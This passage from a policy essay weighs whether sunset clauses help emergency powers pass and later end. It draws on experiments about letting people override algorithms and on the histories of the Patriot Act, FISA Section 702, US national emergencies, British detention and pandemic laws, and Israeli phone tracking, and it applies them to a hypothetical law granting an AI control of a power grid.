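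The experiment does offer some evidence about people's beliefs about q, the chance that a bad grant really ends. Participants who read a bill with either kind of expiry date thought Congress was less likely to keep the law if it didn't work. Liberals trusted expiry dates more than conservatives did, rating the likelihood that Congress would keep a failed law at 2.93 on the same 1 to 7 scale, against 3.60 among conservatives. This fits the approval model, in which an expiry date sways only people who believe it will work. However, Underhill and Ayres proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and liberals and conservatives differ in many other ways.

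### Tying the ending to a test

In theory, a conditional sunset should win over more people than an ordinary one. A supporter who is sure the law works and an opponent who is sure it doesn't can both accept the bill, because each expects the evaluation to prove them right. The experiment gave this idea little support. The conditional version did slightly better with most groups, but the overall difference was not significant.

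The clause's wording may have limited its appeal. It relied on a certificate from the health department, which is part of the executive branch, and a sceptic might doubt that a department would declare its own programme a failure. A similar clause in the grid law would let the minister's staff certify the AI that the minister had chosen. An independent auditor might have reassured more people, but Underhill and Ayres did not test that option.

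### Voters and legislators

The participants were members of the public, so the result shows how voters react to expiry dates but may not hold for legislators. If voters on average like an expiring law no better than a permanent one, an expiry date does little to reduce the votes that legislators risk losing by approving a grant. Any effect of expiry dates on whether bills pass, such as the one Fagan and Bilgel estimated, would then have to come mainly from bargaining among legislators.

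The result may not apply to emergencies. People had time to consider a bill about a long-standing health problem, and the end date was five years away. If Gersen's reasoning about distant deadlines is right, a five-year limit should have a small effect and a 90-day limit a larger one. The experiment couldn't test this, because every expiring law had the same term.

### A little control over an algorithm

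*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied people's willingness to delegate to a machine. The researchers started from the observation that people often refuse to use a statistical model that forecasts better than they do, especially after seeing it make mistakes. They suspected that people dislike being unable to step in when they think the model is wrong.

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high school students had scored on a maths test. They could use their own forecasts or those of a model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles or replace 10 of the 20. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5. The researchers then ran two similar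 experiments online. In one of them, people predicted the number of airline passengers leaving each US state instead of test scores.

| Forecasting task | Participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

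The third experiment varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Similar shares of people chose the model whether they could change them by 10 percentiles (71 percent), 5 (71 percent) or 2 (68 percent). The forecasts were typically off by 17.5 percentiles, yet letting people adjust them by just 2 raised use of the model by 21 percentage points.

People responded to having some control but barely to how much they had, which matters for the critics' argument. If legislators treat expiry dates the same way, a grant whose expiry date rarely takes effect could get almost as many votes as one with a reliable date. Parliament would then approve too many grants, as it did in the approval model when it trusted expiry dates that worked only one time in five.

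In these experiments, however, the extra delegation mostly improved the forecasts. The model forecast better than the participants, and people who could adjust it were more likely to use it, so they usually made smaller errors. The exception was the airline task, where people who could replace ten forecasts outright did no better than people who could change nothing. Some replaced the model's forecasts with numbers so different that they lost the benefit of using it.

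A fourth experiment, with 818 participants, came closer to a first term followed by a renewal vote. In the first round of ten forecasts, some people had to accept the model's forecasts and others could adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues then told everyone how far off their forecasts had been and let them choose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 percent chose to rely on the model without adjustments, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Learning about the errors lowered confidence only among people who had been unable to make adjustments.

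Under the grid law, letting controllers overrule the AI in the first term might similarly make parliament more willing to remove the controllers in the second. But most participants in every group still preferred to keep some control when they could, so probably only a minority of members would want to remove the controllers.

### Choosing the machine, then correcting it badly

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same test-score task with 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants chose between a model's forecast and another person's, rather than between the model and their own judgment. The researchers selected two forecasts that were almost identical and described them as equally accurate. Participants chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the forecast unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust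 it, a statistically significant difference.

The Zurich result supports the earlier finding about control but suggests a much smaller effect, perhaps because the comparison was different. In the American experiments, people who rejected the model could use their own forecasts, which people tend to overrate. Participants in Zurich didn't have that option. They could also adjust the other person's forecast, so the 7 points measure only how much more the option to adjust helped the model than the human.

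The Zurich experiment also tested whether people used the control well. They changed 63 percent of the forecasts, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they changed the worst forecasts less often than the better ones:

| | Forecasts with smaller errors | Worst quarter of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that participants adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of the adjustment | 11.3 percentiles | 9.6 percentiles |

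The final predictions were slightly less accurate when people could adjust them, off by 18.0 percentiles on average against 17.4 when they couldn't. The option to adjust nonetheless made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, against 41).

Participants may have missed the worst errors because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model had used. A model goes badly wrong on students whose results don't match their profiles, and nothing in the profiles identifies those students. A grid controller may be better able to catch an AI's errors, for example by knowing that a district has a dialysis clinic that is missing from the AI's data. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts improved a model's forecasts when they made large changes, but not small ones.

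Real officials don't always use such knowledge. In Catalonia, they can confirm or change the assessments of RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the system 96.8 percent of the time. Yet its positive predictive value is only 18 percent, meaning that more than four in five of the prisoners it flags don't go on to reoffend. Officials may have a good reason to accept false alarms, since they would probably take more blame for releasing a dangerous prisoner than for holding a harmless one. Controllers who fear blame for a blackout might also hesitate to overrule the grid AI.

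### Does it matter whether an AI agent's actions can be undone?

Recent studies of AI agents come closer to the question of reversibility. The results conflict.

Pochampally and colleagues had students use an agent for five tasks. Only in one, emailing a professor, did the agent itself do something the student couldn't undo. Students trusted the agent least on this task, at 3.10 out of 5, against 3.80 to 3.95 on the others. This was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65, against 2.40 to 2.85). One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have paused for a review first.

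This is consistent with the idea that people delegate more willingly when they can undo the result. But the email also went to another person and had social consequences that the other tasks lacked, so reversibility may not explain the difference. High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. Students were fairly relaxed when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, probably because they could check its answer before submitting anything. The researchers also told the students to use the agent for every task, so the ratings measure how they felt about delegating, not whether they would have chosen to.

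In contrast, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people chose to do. They gave 73 students 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Fifty could either do each task by hand or ask an AI assistant to do it. The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for risky operations such as deleting a user. Instead, students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for lookup tasks, and 0.25 per task that changed a record. The differences weren't statistically significant.

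Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use of the assistant. Even students told to rely on it as much as possible used it only modestly more than those given a free choice. If willingness to delegate is mostly a stable personal trait, an expiry date will change few minds, and the invented parliament's 42 firm supporters and 38 firm opponents may be realistic. But Dizon and colleagues call their result inconclusive, because counting messages can't distinguish careful from careless use. The accounts were also part of an experiment, so the students had little reason to worry about deleting one.

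Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. The researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, and asked each about nine everyday tasks. People who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more of the task. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or work tasks.

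Their coding of the written answers only partly supports that conclusion. About 66 percent of the answers asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, and 48 percent asked it to carry out the task itself (an answer could do both). Only 8.8 percent explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule, though some respondents may have taken that right for granted. The researchers also asked the question only of people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task.

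Rules about reversibility can also limit delegation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes software that sorts an agent's actions by whether someone could restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the action, recover only with difficulty, or not undo it at all. An agent's permissions can then depend on the category. In a replay of recorded agent activity, this rule slightly increased the number of harmless actions that needed approval, even though many actions turn out to be reversible. The test involved software, not people, but it shows that carefully checking what can be undone may lead to tighter limits. A parliament that had to establish whether the controllers could really take the grid back might also grant less authority than one that relied only on the expiry date in the law.

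### When automation makes people more cautious

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that people playing a balloon-inflating game took fewer risks when the computer kept pumping until they stopped it than when they pressed a key for every pump. Each pump earned a little money, but the balloon burst at a random point and the player lost whatever that balloon had earned. Risk compensation would predict that people take more risks when a machine does the work and they can stop it at any time.

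On balloons that did not burst, the 55 students stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped for them. Stopping at about 22 would have earned the most, so the extra caution cost them money. A second experiment, with 43 students, may explain this caution. The more of the task the computer controlled, the less in control the students felt and the less risk they took.

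When the player does nothing, the balloon stays the same size in the manual game but keeps growing in the automated game. This resembles the difference between a grant that expires and one that somebody has to revoke. Players may have stopped the computer early because they feared reacting too late. If legislators have the same fear, they might hesitate to grant a power that lasts until somebody ends it, and an expiry date would reduce that hesitation. The experiment can't confirm this, because players chose when to stop, not whether to let the computer pump.

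A third experiment did point towards risk compensation. Chen and Zhang found that players given a more reliable decision aid felt more in control and took more risk. Taking more risk may be sensible, since a better aid makes a given risk less dangerous. It becomes a problem only if people overestimate the aid.

### From a forecasting game to a parliament

In the forecasting experiments, the same person chose the algorithm, corrected it and received the bonus. Under the grid law, parliament would grant the power, a controller would overrule individual decisions, and residents would live with the mistakes. People's eagerness to keep some control for themselves may not carry over to legislators, who would have to rely on a controller they have never met.

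The forecasting experiments also tested letting people override single decisions, not having a power expire, so they offer no direct evidence about expiry dates. At most, they suggest that people may care more about whether a safeguard exists than about how strong it is.

Nobody in these experiments faced a crisis either, and most knew they could lose only a small bonus. Fear could strengthen or weaken the effect of an expiry date. Legislators frightened enough to approve any measure don't need an expiry date to persuade them, but those who fear both a blackout and the AI might vote yes only because the grant will end. Legislators who have seen temporary laws renewed repeatedly may also put less faith in an end date than members of the public do, but may still find it useful in bargaining.

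Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would describe the same ice storm to everyone but randomly vary whether the AI's authority was permanent, expired after 90 days, could be revoked at any time, or came with a controller who could overrule it. Detecting a rise in approval from 42 to 55 percent, the gain in the invented parliament, would take about 230 people per version, or 920 in all. Underhill and Ayres suggested repeating their own experiment with state legislators because there may be too few members of Congress, and state legislators would be good participants here too. Researchers could also tell some participants how often past emergency laws had actually ended, to see whether they still found the expiry date reassuring.

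## What happened to emergency laws with expiry dates

In the approval model, q is the chance that a bad grant really ends, and only the record of past laws can show how high it is. Those laws gave power to presidents, police forces and spy agencies, never to an AI. They are also famous cases, so they can't give a reliable percentage, but they show what tends to happen when the expiry date arrives. The questions for each law are whether the expiry date won votes, whether legislators later renewed, narrowed or dropped the power, and whether officials used it more over time.

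### The Patriot Act

The Bush administration's first draft of the Patriot Act, in September 2001, would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without review by a judge. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee refused to take the bill up, as Vermeule recounts in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008). The final act limited detention to seven days and let judges review it. House Republicans also insisted on expiry dates for many of the most disputed powers, over vehement objections from the president's negotiators.

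The White House would have had little reason to fight an end date if it had been sure of renewal, so it probably expected the second vote to be politically difficult.

The act passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. With margins that wide, the expiry dates can't have decided the final vote. They may have mattered earlier, when a committee was still blocking the bill, but nobody knows whether the committee would have kept blocking a version without them.

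When the first term ran out, Congress extended two of the 16 expiring provisions for the four years the Senate had been asking for, and in March 2006 it made the other 14 permanent, with modest changes to satisfy some of the critics.

One of the two remaining provisions was Section 215, which let the FBI ask a secret court for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006, less than three months after the renewal, the court approved an order under Section 215 for the records of nearly all calls that major phone companies handled. The government had been collecting such records since 2001 without any court's approval. The court renewed the order about every 90 days, more than thirty times by mid-2013.

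Use of the power grew enormously, but a count of court orders would barely show it because a handful of orders covered most of the country's phone calls.

Most members of Congress knew nothing about the phone programme when they renewed the law in 2006. Between December 2009 and May 2011, Congress extended the expiring powers four more times without changing them. By then some members had received classified briefings, but they couldn't discuss the programme openly, so public debate on the extensions left it out.

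In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked one of the phone orders. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The powers were next due to expire on June 1. The Senate's leaders wanted a plain extension but couldn't get one in time, so the powers lapsed for a day. Congress then restored them in the USA Freedom Act, which ended the government's bulk collection of phone records.

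The leak and the court ruling did much to bring about this change. But if the powers had been permanent, the Senate's leaders could have kept them unchanged by doing nothing. It seems that the expiry date gave Congress a chance to correct the law every few years, which it could use only once it knew what to correct.

Section 215 expired for good in March 2020. The House and Senate had passed different renewal bills, and President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The FBI fell back on a narrower pre-2001 power, though it could still use Section 215 in investigations begun before the lapse. So two of the original 16 provisions ended, more than 18 years after Congress passed them as emergency measures.

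### Section 702: wider and narrower at each renewal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. It began as a secret programme after September 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Bush administration found the 1978 act's procedures too burdensome, so it ran the programme outside the act and relied on other legal theories. The programme came to light in 2005. Instead of confessing and facing judgment, as Gross would have wanted, officials sought legal authority for the future.

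A court first approved a version of the programme, but in May 2007 it insisted on approving each target itself. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap". In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which gave the government most of what it wanted, but only for 180 days. Democrats controlled both chambers and distrusted the president, and Gersen expected temporary laws under those conditions.

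That act expired in February 2008, and Congress put nothing in its place for five months. In July it passed a fuller law, including Section 702, to last until the end of 2012. The 180-day law was a step toward one that lasted more than four years.

| Year | House vote | New term | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | To end of 2012 | First version of Section 702 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | To end of 2017 | None |
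| 2018 | 256–164 | To end of 2023 | New rules for searching the data; limits on the FBI |
| 2024 | 273–147 | Two years | More limits on the FBI; more companies and topics covered |

The 2018 renewal required the attorney general to adopt rules for searching the collected data, and it restricted the FBI's searches. It also set conditions for restarting "abouts" collection, the gathering of messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one. The agencies needed a court's approval and, except in urgent cases, first had to give Congress 30 days to examine the plan. The 2024 renewal banned the practice.

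#### A shorter term that did win votes

The 2024 renewal is the best evidence in these histories that a shorter term can change votes. Congress had already extended the December 2023 deadline to April 2024 in the annual defence bill. Donald Trump, then out of office, urged allies to "Kill FISA", as JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) reported. Nineteen Republicans blocked the House from debating a five-year renewal. Speaker Mike Johnson cut the term to two years, partly so that a re-elected Trump could revisit the law, and the House passed the shorter renewal two days later.

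The two bills were otherwise nearly the same, so the comparison is close to ideal. However, it involves a renewal rather than a first grant, and the objectors were also bargaining over other things. The main dispute was whether agencies should need a warrant to search the data for Americans' messages, and a proposal to require one failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote.

#### Did officials use it more?

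The number of surveillance targets under FISA Section 702 nearly quadrupled between 2013 and 2025, and the law's expiry dates in those years did not slow the growth. The government's first published estimate, for 2013, was 89,138 targets, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official figure for 2025 as 349,823.

By contrast, the FBI reported that its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office described the rise, which was about a third, as slight. Most of the fall seems to have come from approval procedures that the FBI itself adopted as a renewal fight approached and revelations of misuse were in the news. The 2024 law then made those procedures binding. Elizabeth Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told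 Congress that the real number may be much higher because the FBI fails to track all its searches.

The renewals thus narrowed the part of the power that Congress argued about, while other parts expanded. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade, and extended the duty to cooperate to service providers with access to communications equipment. Goitein said this brought in a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee stress that the same law made more than 50 reforms to protect civil liberties. Both descriptions are accurate. A law that has to pass again attracts amendments from everyone with a stake in it, including the agencies.

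### The lapse of June 2026

The two-year term ended in April 2026, and this time the bargaining failed.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Renew for five years | Failed in the House |
| Mid-April | Renew for 18 months | Failed in the House |
| April 17 | Extend to April 30 | Passed |
| April 29 | Renew for three years, with changes | Passed the House, 235–191 |
| April 30 | Extend to June 12 | Passed, 261–111 in the House |
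| June 5 | Procedural vote on renewal | Failed in the Senate |
| June 11 | Another short extension | Failed in the House |

New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported that President Trump, who had wanted to kill the law in 2024, now demanded the 18-month renewal. The House went on to approve three years, even though Congress had accepted ten days but not 18 months, which seems to strongly support the view that short terms are easier to pass. The three-year bill evidently won votes that the shorter term had not because of provisions missing from the 18-month version. According to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026), it added criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to explain its searches about Americans in writing.

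By June, a short term no longer helped renewal pass. Trump had named Bill Pulte as temporary head of the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the authority until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. In 2024, 147 House Democrats had voted for renewal. On June 11, 2026, all but seven opposed a short extension, as did 19 Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The authority was almost the same as in 2024, but different people held it. Lauenroth's argument that expiry dates move power to Congress predicts this outcome, because opponents did not need a two-thirds majority to take the authority back.

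Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but the surveillance continued. A court approves the programme each year and last did so in March. The law lets an approval already in force continue until it expires, so the Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that companies must still comply with existing orders and keep their protection from lawsuits. No court had ruled on this for Section 702 by July, but in 2008 the surveillance court upheld similar wording in the expired Protect America Act.

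Continued collection removed most of the pressure on Congress to act. Before the deadline, members of both parties had described renewal as make-or-break. A month later, the House was waiting for the Senate, and both had moved on to other business. Representative Derrick Van Orden said the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

Two senior Republican senators had meanwhile asked the administration to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. If a president can replace an expired statute by order, the lapse changes the power's legal basis more than the power itself. The Bush administration's secret programme had started in much the same way.

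After the Democrats won the House and Senate in the November midterms, supporters of Section 702 again pushed for a quick renewal. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that one of them, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew the programme before the new Congress met because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) objected on behalf of a coalition that expected more leverage in the new Congress. As of November 18 Congress had not decided.

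Himes and his opponents agreed that the date of the renewal vote could decide its result. An expiry date guarantees a second vote, but the side that schedules it can still choose a favorable time or attach the renewal to a larger bill that members feel they must pass. A minister who wanted to keep the grid AI could put its renewal in the budget.

### A war authorisation with no end date

Congress passed the 2001 authorisation of military force three days after the September 11 attacks, and it has no expiry date. Legislators instead restrained the president through its wording.

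The White House had asked for the power to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression, standing authority to spend whatever the president thought necessary, and a waiver of the restrictions on foreign aid. Vermeule reports that Congress rejected all three and authorised force only against those responsible for September 11 and those who harboured them. Minutes before the Senate voted, the White House asked to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly allowed military force at home. The Senate's leaders refused.

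The lawmakers who wrote limits into the authorisation did not ask for an end date, and those limits weakened over time. Successive administrations read the authorisation as covering "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in the text, and eventually used it against Islamic State, a group that had split from al-Qaeda and was fighting against it. Lauenroth partly blames Congress, arguing that its refusal to vote on new conflicts has at times pushed presidents to stretch old laws. During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, congressional leaders privately agreed with the president but would not put the question to a vote.

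Congress repealed the 2002 authorisation for the Iraq war, which had no expiry date, in December 2025, 23 years after passing it. Section 215, which had expiry dates, ended after 18 years. Supporters of expiry dates might hope for a much larger difference, although Congress did correct the worst feature of Section 215 in 2015 and never narrowed the Iraq authorisation.

The near-unanimous vote in 2001 suggests that an expiry date affects a law's chances of passing least in the first weeks after a shocking attack, though laws passed then may be the ones for which an expiry date is most useful later.

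### Does panic produce too much power?

Vermeule concludes more broadly from these bargains that emergency lawmaking does not systematically give the executive too much power or too little. Critics of emergency laws assume that fear, haste and solidarity push legislators to grant more power than is wise, but he argues that the same forces also restrain the executive.

Vermeule compares real legislatures with a "rational legislature", which revises its estimate of the danger as evidence comes in and grants new power accordingly. Such a legislature would usually grant some extra power after a terrorist attack. The dispute is over whether real legislatures grant more than that, and Vermeule thinks they sometimes do and sometimes grant too little.

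A president who needs a law urgently is in a weak position against anyone who can delay it, so civil libertarians and opposition parties can win concessions, as House Republicans did over the Patriot Act. Public solidarity also helps them, because a president asking for national unity can't easily push through a partisan bill.

Vermeule's third case is Britain after the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people. Tony Blair's government wanted to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, up from 14. Blair had a majority of more than 60 seats, but in November the House of Commons rejected the proposal by 322 votes to 291 and settled on 28 days. Dozens of Labour members voted against the government. The example of the invented minister who holds 55 of 100 seats assumes that a governing party always votes as its leaders wish, and here Labour did not.

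In all three cases the executive got less power than it asked for, but it may still have received too much. A government that expects to bargain will ask for more than it needs, as Vermeule acknowledges, and nobody can observe the ideal amount. He also calls his three laws a small set, and the set leaves out emergency bills that legislators refused.

The bigger problem is that he judges the laws mainly as they stood on the day they passed. The authorisation of force was fairly narrow in 2001 and very broad fifteen years later, and Section 215 looked like a modest power over business records until the government used it to collect records of nearly everyone's phone calls. A legislature can bargain well at the start and still lose control afterwards. If these laws do tend to give governments too much power, the cause may be what happens after the vote.

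Vermeule and Berman also interpret the Patriot Act's expiry dates in opposite ways. Vermeule sees them as a restriction that legislators forced on an unwilling president, while Berman sees them as a concession that persuaded worried legislators to accept a dangerous law. The evidence supports Vermeule's view for 2001, when the White House objected to the expiry dates, and Berman's for 2006, when 14 provisions became permanent.

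His argument covers only laws passed within a year of a mass-casualty terrorist attack, so it doesn't apply directly to an ice storm. He cites a study of US environmental disasters which found that individual members of Congress were less likely to vote for bills tied to a highly visible disaster, apparently in part because those bills were extreme. A frightening event can therefore make a legislature harder to persuade.

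### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

In 1976, four presidential emergencies were still in force in the United States, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Senate investigators had found some 470 laws that gave presidents special powers during an emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the powers that rested on the old emergencies and set rules for new ones.

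Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can still declare an emergency alone, but it lapses after a year unless the president renews it by sending Congress a notice and publishing it. Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency through a resolution of both chambers that the president could not veto, and promised to meet every six months to consider whether each emergency should end.

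The yearly expiry has done very little to end US national emergencies, because the president, who holds the emergency powers, can renew them with a signature. President Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties kept renewing it for more than four decades after the hostages came home in January 1981. Congress mostly ignored its duty to consider every six months whether to end each emergency.

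In 1983, the Supreme Court held in INS v. Chadha, a deportation case, that Congress can't cancel executive action without passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress could therefore no longer end a national emergency without giving the president a chance to veto, and in 1985 it amended the National Emergencies Act to reflect this.

In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Those votes would have ended it under the 1976 rules, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two thirds it needed to override him. Congress tried again later that year, with the same result.

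Congress can end an emergency by simple majority if the president doesn't veto the resolution. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid emergency, which his administration had already planned to end a month later.

By early 2019 presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the act, and 31 were still in force. Rozenshtein's more recent count is above 40 in force. Comparing these totals with the four emergencies of 1976 is misleading, because a single old emergency could give presidents powers on any subject for decades, so they had little need to declare another. Since then they have usually declared a separate emergency for each foreign threat, most often to freeze the assets of particular governments or groups. As with the 90-day grid grants, there are more grants and each one covers less.

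A declaration doesn't need a legislative vote, so whether its expiry date wins votes is hardly relevant. The date may still make a declaration easier to defend in public, since a president can describe it as lasting a year. In the approval model, this kind of expiry date has a q close to zero for any power the president wants to keep.

### Two British powers that lapsed

The 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects would expire and drop back to 14 days unless Parliament renewed it, normally every year. Parliament renewed it several times under Labour. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 renewed the limit once, for six months, while reviewing counterterrorism law, then let it lapse in January 2011. The limit returned to 14 days and stayed there.

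The expiry date may well have helped to win votes in 2005, when the Commons was looking for a compromise between 14 and 90 days' detention. Use of the power did not grow, and by the time it lapsed, the police had held nobody for more than 14 days since 2007. This is probably the cleanest reversion among these cases, but the power had already fallen out of use and the government in office had not created it.

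The Coronavirus Act was a much larger law. The Commons passed it in one day in March 2020 without a recorded vote, and it became law two days later. It let ministers ban gatherings and close premises, let officials detain people who might be infectious, relaxed councils' duties towards people needing care, and changed the rules on courts, inquests and sick pay. Most of it would expire after two years. Members of several parties had asked for stricter limits, and the government agreed to a Commons vote every six months. These concessions helped the bill pass quickly and with broad agreement, but it would be hard to show that they changed the outcome, since nobody forced a vote on the bill.

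The Commons kept the act going by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. Members had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so anyone who disliked the detention powers could remove them only by voting down help for the health service as well. In the act's first year, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the charges that police had brought under the detention powers and found that all of them were wrong. Ministers chose to give up some powers early.

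The act expired on schedule in March 2022, apart from a few provisions on courts, inquests and sick pay that ministers kept for up to six more months. Parliament made some of the courtroom changes permanent in other laws.

The Coronavirus Act's expiry date was a success, though a smaller one than it appears. The government made England's lockdown rules mainly under a 1984 public health law that has no expiry date. Those rules ended, but the government can still issue new ones, so Britain kept its strongest pandemic powers.

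### Which powers ended, and why

Five of the powers in these histories lapsed and did not return within days.

| Power | Lapsed | Did the government still want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act | February 2008 | Yes, and it got a longer-lasting law in July |
| British 28-day detention | January 2011 | No, a new government had taken over |
| Last expiring Patriot Act powers | March 2020 | Officials did, but the president threatened a veto |
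| Coronavirus Act | March 2022 | Mostly not |
| Section 702 | June 2026 | Yes, and it was still seeking renewal in November |

Expiry dates worked best on powers that the government no longer cared about. That is still useful, because unused emergency powers without an end date tend to stay in law, as those from the American emergencies of 1933 and 1950 did. But a bad grant is most dangerous when the holder wants to keep it, and the record in those cases is much less encouraging. Congress replaced the Protect America Act with a more durable version, and the future of Section 702 is undecided.

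q is not always close to zero when the government wants a power. Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and cut back the FBI's searches in 2024, though the government kept a reduced version of each power. In the approval model, a grant either ends or continues, but in these histories it most often continues with changes. For a parliament considering the grid law, an expiry date could be valuable even if the AI were never removed, provided each renewal produced better rules for it.

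Legislators narrowed emergency powers only when they knew how officials had used them. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 215 while the phone programme was secret, but restricted Section 702 after reports of misuse came out. An AI that rations electricity should leave a fuller record than a spy agency, but the record helps only if legislators see it before they vote.

The lapse of Section 702 also shows a drafting problem whose effect can be calculated with the approval model. The model's version of the grid law has a six-month term, and with a perfectly reliable expiry date, a legislator should approve it if the chance of success is above 0.23. If the law also lets operating orders already in force run to their own end dates, and the operator issues a nine-month order in the last week, a bad grant lasts 15 months and does 30 units of damage. The threshold then rises to 30/70, or 0.43.

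A legislator who thinks the grant has a 30 percent chance of working, and who hasn't noticed the clause, expects a benefit of 12 and damage of 8.4. The true expected damage is 21, so voting for the grant is a mistake even though the law is certain to expire on time. Parliament could prevent this by adding one sentence to the law that ends every order made under it on the day the law expires.

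## Temporary permissions for automated systems

In all those histories, people held the power, but a few governments have also given automated systems temporary permissions. Well-documented cases come from Israel, France and the US state of Utah. Israel's was the only emergency grant in the strict sense, and only Utah's lets a machine make a decision that would normally need a licensed professional.

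### Phone tracking in Israel

When the pandemic began, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had spent almost two decades collecting data on the country's phones, including whom people called and where they were. The database, known as the Tool, was meant to stop terrorism, and most Israelis first heard of it from a newspaper in 2020.

During the pandemic the health ministry sent the Shin Bet the details of people who had tested positive. The agency's system worked out where each patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been within two metres of them for at least 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to quarantine.

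The tracking began around March 8, 2020, without any legal basis, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*. The government issued emergency regulations about a week later. On March 19 the Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop in five days unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up committees to oversee it by then. The Knesset did so on the day of the deadline.

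At the end of March the government replaced the regulations with a cabinet decision that ran until the end of April. The Supreme Court of Israel, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), accepted that decision because the danger was so urgent. But it held that urgency counts for less each time a government wants to extend a temporary measure. Any further tracking would need a law passed by the whole Knesset, and that law should be temporary. The principle resembles Ackerman's escalator, but relies on judges instead of a rising vote threshold.

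The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel Reauthorizes Shin Bet's Coronavirus Location Tracking* recounts that the government drafted the law and then shelved it, reportedly at the request of the Shin Bet's director. Infections were low, and the agency had traced only one patient in two weeks. The tracking stopped around June 10.

Three weeks later the spy agency's tracking resumed. Infections were rising, and Zvi Hauser, chairman of the responsible committee, told the Knesset that there was "no civilian alternative", according to The Jakarta Post's *Israel redeploys spy agency to track virus cases as numbers rise* (2020). At Hauser's suggestion the Knesset split the bill in two. On July 1 it passed one part, which would last only 21 days. The other, which members could debate in the meantime, became law later that month and was due to run until January 2021. The very short term let members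 grant the power before they had finished debating it, which is close to what critics of expiry dates describe.

The longer law limited each authorisation of tracking to 21 days and required the government to consider whether other methods would do. According to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), the government renewed the authorisations almost automatically and put little effort into alternatives, partly because the Tool was already available. The temporary law of July 1 had allowed wide use of the Tool whenever there were more than 200 new cases a day, but the average in the last week of June was already above 500.

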